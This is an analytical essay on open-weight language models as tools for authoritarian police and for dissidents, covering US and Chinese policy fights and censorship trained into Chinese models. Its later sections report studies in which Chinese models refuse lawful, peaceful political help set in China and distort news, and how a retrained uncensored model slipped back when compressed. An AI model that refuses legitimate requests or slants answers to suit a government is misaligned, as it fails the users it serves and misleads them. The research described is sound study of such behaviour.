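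Governments commonly build language models on open weights released by others. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* draws on an index of 139 government-backed AI projects in 56 jurisdictions outside the United States and China. Fifty of these projects are language models. Of the 40 that disclose how they were built, 19 started from existing open weights, 17 were built from scratch and 4 combined both methods. The index includes democracies as well as dictatorships, and its figures don't cover policing.

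Cost is one reason. *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* (Munga, 2026) describes African developers choosing models based on affordability, access and agency, meaning control over what they build. A police ministry presumably cares about these things too. In Uganda, developers fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen-3 into a local-language chatbot, which the Jamestown Foundation reports softens criticism of Uganda's government. Although the chatbot is not a surveillance system, a ministry could adapt the same weights to read posts in the same language.

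Without open weights, such a ministry could still pay for a hosted service. A Chinese provider would have little reason to close the account of a friendly government's police, but the ministry would have to send its files on domestic opponents to a foreign company. Some governments would hesitate to do that even with an ally, so the main benefit of open weights for a poorer state is independence. That independence may be incomplete because, as Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, China gives the weights away and sells the products around them. A ministry without engineers might buy a finished system from a Chinese company, as several African governments did with cameras, and still depend on that company.

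There is no public case yet of a poorer authoritarian government using a downloaded Chinese language model to identify or arrest critics, but OpenAI's investigations would miss a ministry that never used ChatGPT.

### From guarding American weights to distrusting Chinese ones

Members of Congress worried about open models before most of them worried about Chinese models. In June 2023, after the weights of the first Llama leaked, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg about the risk that it would be used for fraud, malware and harassment. By May 2024 lawmakers were worried about China, and a bipartisan group in the House introduced the ENFORCE Act, which would have given the Commerce Department clear authority to control exports of AI models. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 3, but it did not become law.

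The Biden administration did not restrict open models. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, it issued a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The rule exempted published weights because the administration judged that their benefits outweighed their risks for the time being. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May.

DeepSeek's R1 appeared a week after the rule. By the end of January, Hawley had introduced a bill to ban imports of Chinese AI technology and exports of American AI technology to China. In its April 2025 report *DeepSeek Unmasked*, the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of sending Americans' data to China, shaping answers to suit the Party, copying American models through distillation and relying on restricted Nvidia chips. Over the previous year, China hawks' worries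 had shifted from what Beijing could do with Llama to how DeepSeek could harm Americans.

The Atlantic Council points out that the charge about data applies to DeepSeek's app, which sends whatever users type to servers in China, but not to the downloaded model. The charges about distillation and chips concern how DeepSeek made its models, so they apply whether people use the app or download the model.

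In July 2025 the Trump administration officially endorsed open models. Its AI Action Plan said that they had "geostrategic value" because they could become the standard for business and research around the world, and that America needed leading open models "founded on American values". It let each developer decide whether to release its models openly. The plan encouraged the spread of American models but called for tighter controls on American chips. It also called for government studies of how closely Chinese models follow Communist Party positions.

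That did not settle the matter inside the government. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI laboratories to its Entity List, which would effectively have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence. Security officials also considered an advisory to discourage American companies from using the models. The release of Kimi K3 revived these efforts. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the administration seemed certain to list some Chinese companies. Instead, the administration considered sanctions and trade bans but backed off for the time being after objections from Silicon Valley, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

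The most visible objection was an open letter of 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Twenty-five companies signed it at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, according to Fortune (2026). Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The version published in August lists 273 names, including Meta and Amazon but not Anthropic. Ollama, whose program would have run the Llama model in the Peer Review code, is also listed.

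The signatories argued that open weights spread the benefits of AI, strengthen competition and let outsiders find flaws, and they asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions". They conceded that a developer loses control of weights once it publishes them. They did not name China or mention government surveillance. Many of them sell chips, cloud computing or software to people who use open models, so they too had a commercial interest.

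Anthropic replied that it had never sought a ban on open weights and agreed with much of the letter. It disputed the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. It also said that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would not stop bad actors, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Such a ban would not prevent repression abroad either, because a police ministry in Minsk, for example, could still use Qwen.

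Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that in August the White House left open models out of its AI framework, which relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. By then the official position was to support American open models, but officials had postponed a decision on Chinese ones. In November, Meyers was still asking in *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) whether anyone could carry out a ban.

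### Beijing's own doubts

Beijing may restrict Chinese models before Washington does. According to The Wire China, Reuters revealed in July 2026 that China's commerce ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including by barring public release. Nine days later, in a speech at a conference in Shanghai, Xi Jinping supported open source but also called for laws and monitoring to keep AI secure. Webster takes this as a sign that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead it to restrict open releases, but thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could.

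On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve national defence or core government work. Vivek Chilukuri, in CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* (October 2026), saw the draft as a potential shift away from China's long embrace of open-weight models.

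China's draft export rules would only partly restrict foreign access to its models. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that open-source exports would get simplified licensing and that technology already in the public domain would fall outside the controls. A foreign police force could therefore keep using every Chinese model it had already downloaded, and those are good enough for sorting posts. The draft also exempts access through APIs, websites and apps. If Beijing stopped the release of its best future models, a friendly government could still rent them from a Chinese company, but the company would see what that government's police were asking and could cut them off.

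## What open models offer dissidents, and the censorship some of them carry

A company that can see what the police type into its model can see their critics' messages too. When a dissident asks ChatGPT for help, OpenAI gets the same kind of record it had of the Chinese police user whose plans it published.

### One request by two routes

Suppose an organiser in Belarus asks an AI model to help plan a march, and types in the meeting point and the stewards' names. A closed service requires an account, opened with an email address or phone number that the police may be able to link to the organiser, and a subscription also requires a payment card. Encryption hides the request from the local internet provider on its way to the company's servers, but the provider can still see that the organiser has connected to an AI service, unless a virtual private network (VPN) disguises the connection. The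 company has to decrypt the request before the model can process it, and it usually stores the conversation.

The stored conversation is the greatest danger. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) warns that governments can demand it from the AI company, and rogue employees or spies can steal it. Alex Gladstein is chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that supports dissidents. Gladstein adds that big AI companies comply with government requests so they can stay in business in some countries, citing OpenAI's transparency reports. Those reports count requests for user data. They are evidence that a government can get data this way, but not that a dictatorship has used it to find a dissident.

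If the organiser downloads an open-weight model instead, most of these exposures disappear.

| What could expose the organiser | Closed service | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Email address or phone number | None needed |
| Payment | Card in the user's name | None, apart from the computer |
| Internet traffic | A connection for every session | One download |
| Stored requests | On the company's servers | On the user's own disk, if the program saves them |
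| Government demand to the company | Can produce the conversation | The company has nothing to hand over |
| Seized computer | Police may find the chat history | Police may find the chat history and the model |
| Spyware | Records what the user types | Records what the user types |

The last two rows matter a great deal in a police state. Officers who force someone to unlock a laptop can read whatever is on it, and spyware copies text before it reaches any model. The software around a model can also leak data. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #6* (2026) warns that Clawdbot, an assistant that runs on the user's machine and can send emails and install programs, could expose the entire computer if set up badly. An assistant that searches the web also sends out its search terms, even when the model runs on the user's own machine.

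Governments can also block downloads, as China has done with Hugging Face since 2023, although Gladstein writes that no one can stop people from downloading a model from a site like it. People in China can still use a VPN, a domestic site or a copy on a friend's USB stick. Once someone has the file, the model works even during an internet shutdown like those in Iran in 2026, when a closed service would be useless.

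### What the digital rights groups argued

Digital rights groups defended open models early, though at first mostly for reasons other than helping dissidents. In March 2024, during NTIA's inquiry, 23 organisations and 24 academics sent the Commerce Department a letter organised by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a Washington civil liberties group, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024) argued that open models let journalists, regulators and researchers check AI systems for discrimination, and let communities build services that big companies neglect. It called for policy based on clear evidence of marginal risk, and conceded that openness can make some risks worse. One of the academics, Joelle Pineau, also worked for Meta, which had an obvious interest in the outcome.

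That is a case for holding AI companies to account in a country where people can do so safely. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024) addressed the dissident's problem more directly in its own comments to NTIA. It said that some models, such as Mistral 7B (7 billion parameters), can run on a laptop or even a phone, so data need not be sent over the internet to a cloud service. It also acknowledged that the publisher of such a model cannot recall it or consistently monitor its users.

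Writing for the think tank New America, Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) argued in *Comments of New America's Open Technology Institute* that China, Iran and North Korea could train their own models. They also thought the Chinese government would avoid American open models because it would fear hidden security flaws and could not control the models as tightly as it wanted. The first argument has held up well for China, but the second looks weaker now that Chinese military researchers have adapted Meta's Llama and OpenAI has found monitoring code that used it.

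More recently, the digital rights organisation Access Now has presented openness as a way for people to gain control over AI. Giandana Gigena (2026), in *Openness in AI development*, describes it as a path to long-term independence and cites existing projects as support. Gladstein makes a much stronger claim, that open weights are the "only way" a dissident can use AI for research and creative work without leaking information to the regime.

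### What activists have done with AI

Translation is the simplest use. Google's TranslateGemma, a set of open models covering 55 languages, can translate a document on a laptop with no internet connection. An exile group could use it on witness statements too sensitive to paste into a website. The foundation has also taught an exiled Burmese activist, Win Ko Ko Aung, to run a model with Ollama, the same program that appeared in the Peer Review code. Hsu, a research fellow at the foundation, says it ran a training session on grant applications with the financial manager of the Anti-Corruption Foundation, which the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny founded.

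Other activists have used AI to write software. Farida Nabourema, a Togolese activist, built a virtual museum about Sylvanus Olympio, Togo's only democratically elected president, whom soldiers killed in 1963. Gladstein has seen apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests more securely. Bitchat, a messaging app written largely by AI, passes encrypted messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth. Hundreds of thousands of Ugandans installed it in January 2026, when the government cut off the internet before an election.

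Most of this is testimony from an organisation that trains activists to use AI and funds some of the tools it recommends. The examples are believable, but nobody has measured how much time activists save, whether they reach more people or whether fewer of them go to prison. The person who built a museum or a messaging app with AI may also have used a closed model, so these examples show that AI was useful but not that open models were. At the foundation's hackathon in January 2026, where developers built tools with eight dissidents in 28 hours, most teams used Claude Code, Anthropic's closed programming assistant.

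### Are open weights the only safe option?

The hackathon shows that closed models can help dissidents, at least with work that reveals little. Asking for code for a generic messaging app reveals less than asking for help with tomorrow's march. The foundation praised Claude Code but warned users that Anthropic might be able to see their queries and files.

Dissidents also have options between a normal account and a local model. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #5* (2025) describes proxies, which mix one person's requests with other people's before passing them to a model. Some accept Bitcoin and ask for no personal details. A proxy makes it harder to tell who sent a request, but the model's provider still receives the text, so a request that names the stewards of a march exposes them.

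A secure enclave offers more protection, because this sealed part of a server decrypts and processes requests without letting the server's owner read them. The Human Rights Foundation said in December 2025 that only open models were available this way, which would support Gladstein's claim about open weights, though not the need to run them locally. But closed models can technically use enclaves too, and Apple announced a similar design for its own closed models in 2024. Users still have to trust the enclave's design, as the foundation's *AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #13* points out about Tinfoil, a company that offers Kimi K3 this way.

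People use such services because good models are too big to run on their own computers. *Beyond Release* (2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it, which also requires computing resources, technical skill and a model useful for the task.

Compressing an 8-billion-parameter model to four bits per parameter reduces its weights to 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Kimi K3 needs 350 times as much. Gladstein calls local AI the "holy grail" but says it is at an early stage and models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the assistants activists need. That is a serious limit for someone whose only computer is a phone. Small models can still do narrow jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) mentions East African farmers who use their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves without a signal.

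Gladstein's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule. It is nearly right when the text of a request would itself endanger people, because hiding the sender's identity isn't enough. Even then, someone who can't afford a powerful computer may be able to use an enclave, if they trust it.

### Does the state gain as much?

In the Human Rights Foundation's *HRF's Alex Gladstein Discusses AI and the Future of Human Rights* (2026), Gladstein answers the objection that dictators get the same models by saying that Putin already has armies, banks, lawyers and design firms, while the people do not. If a model does the work of one extra employee, a group of three activists grows by a third, while a police operation with 300 staff grows by a third of one per cent.

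However, the police can run many copies of a model and have far more work for them. The bureau that collects a million posts a day can use one graphics card to replace hundreds of shifts of reading. Activists have no comparable amount of data, and they can't arrest anyone. An organiser who plans a march in complete privacy still has to tell people about it, and the police can read the announcement or plant an informer in the group. Gladstein doesn't deny that rulers benefit, and the Human Rights Foundation's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders* (2026) accepts that despots will continue to use AI to upgrade repression.

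Without open weights, China's police could still use closed models from Chinese companies, which would have little choice but to cooperate. A Chinese dissident would be left with services whose owners can usually read the request. By this comparison, open weights matter more to the dissident, even though the state does more with its models. The argument is weaker where a government has no AI industry of its own, because open weights also make its police independent of foreign companies.

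### How censorship gets into the weights

Many of the strongest models a dissident can download come from China, where the law restricts what models may generate. Rules issued in 2023 require AI services to follow "core socialist values" and prevent content that incites subversion or harms national unity. According to the Jamestown Foundation, developers in practice have to keep politically sensitive material out of the training data and filter their models' output.

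A developer can carry out these rules at three points. It can leave forbidden material out of the text the model first learns from, so that the model knows less about it. It can then train the model on examples of refusals or official answers until it produces them itself. Finally, it can run a separate filter on its own service that blocks a question or deletes an answer. People who download the model don't get the filter, so an answer that disappears halfway through on the company's website may appear in full on a laptop. They do get the results of the training, including any refusals the model learned, because those are in the weights.

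*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed test so far. The researchers gave ten models 216 requests, in English, for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. A third of the requests were set in China, a third in a foreign democracy and a third in invented towns, with otherwise identical wording. Four of the models were Chinese: DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max.

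| Models | Refused, set in China | Refused, set in a foreign democracy | Refused, set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed help with a petition in a Canadian city, but told a user with the same petition in China to go through official channels. The Chinese models would help a dissident in Caracas most of the time, but usually not one in Chengdu. They also refused 60 per cent of requests for help organising people, compared with 33 per cent of requests for help expressing an opinion, and often refused to help organise even in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese censorship similarly found that censors tolerate some criticism but remove posts that could bring people together.

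When the researchers repeated the test in Chinese, the gap in refusal rates between requests about China and those about other countries shrank from 62 percentage points to about 20, partly because the models became more evasive. They deflected 23 per cent of the political requests in Chinese, against 2 per cent in English, for example by recommending official channels without refusing. The researchers also counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals and could not separate them from refusals by the model itself, so a downloaded copy might refuse less often. The bottom row of the table comes closest to what someone could run on a laptop, but it averages an American model with a Chinese one.

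Liu and colleagues also asked the Chinese models to classify the requests as organising or mere opinion, instead of helping with them. DeepSeek and Qwen matched the researchers' labels at least 97 per cent of the time. A monitoring tool does the same kind of sorting. The test sentences were tidy and far easier to classify than real posts full of slang and jokes, but the result suggests that built-in censorship hinders dissidents more than police, because a model that won't help to write a petition can still flag one.

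A user who meets a refusal can see it and try another model, but slanted answers are harder to notice. The Jamestown Foundation cites three European assessments in which leading Chinese models distorted information about Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The Ugandan chatbot built on Qwen repeated Beijing's preferred accounts of China even after local fine-tuning. An activist who uses such a model to summarise foreign news might never learn what the summary left out.

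### Retraining a censored model

Because the weights are public, other developers can try to undo the censorship. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1. Perplexity had experts list about 300 topics that China censors, collected questions about them in several languages and trained the model further on factual answers. It reported that the new version answered such questions and still reasoned as well as the original. An activist could hardly do this alone, but anyone can use a model that a company has retrained and published.

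Removing the censorship doesn't always work. Rager and colleagues found in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) that a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776 resisted censorship at full precision, but a compressed copy again gave refusals in line with the Communist Party's positions. This matters to dissidents because most people who run a large model on their own computer use a compressed copy. The China Media Project, a research group, found that some companies offering DeepSeek's model outside China tried to remove its bias and failed, while others didn't try. The work also has to be repeated for each new Chinese model.

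Dissidents can instead use models made outside China. In 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer and Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, both open-weight models that run on personal computers. The smaller versions of Mistral 3, from the French company Mistral, also run offline. The American institute Ai2 published the training data of its Olmo 3 models as well as their weights, so researchers can check what went into them. An ordinary laptop can't run Kimi K3, and many of the models it can run come from developers who don't have to follow Beijing's rules.
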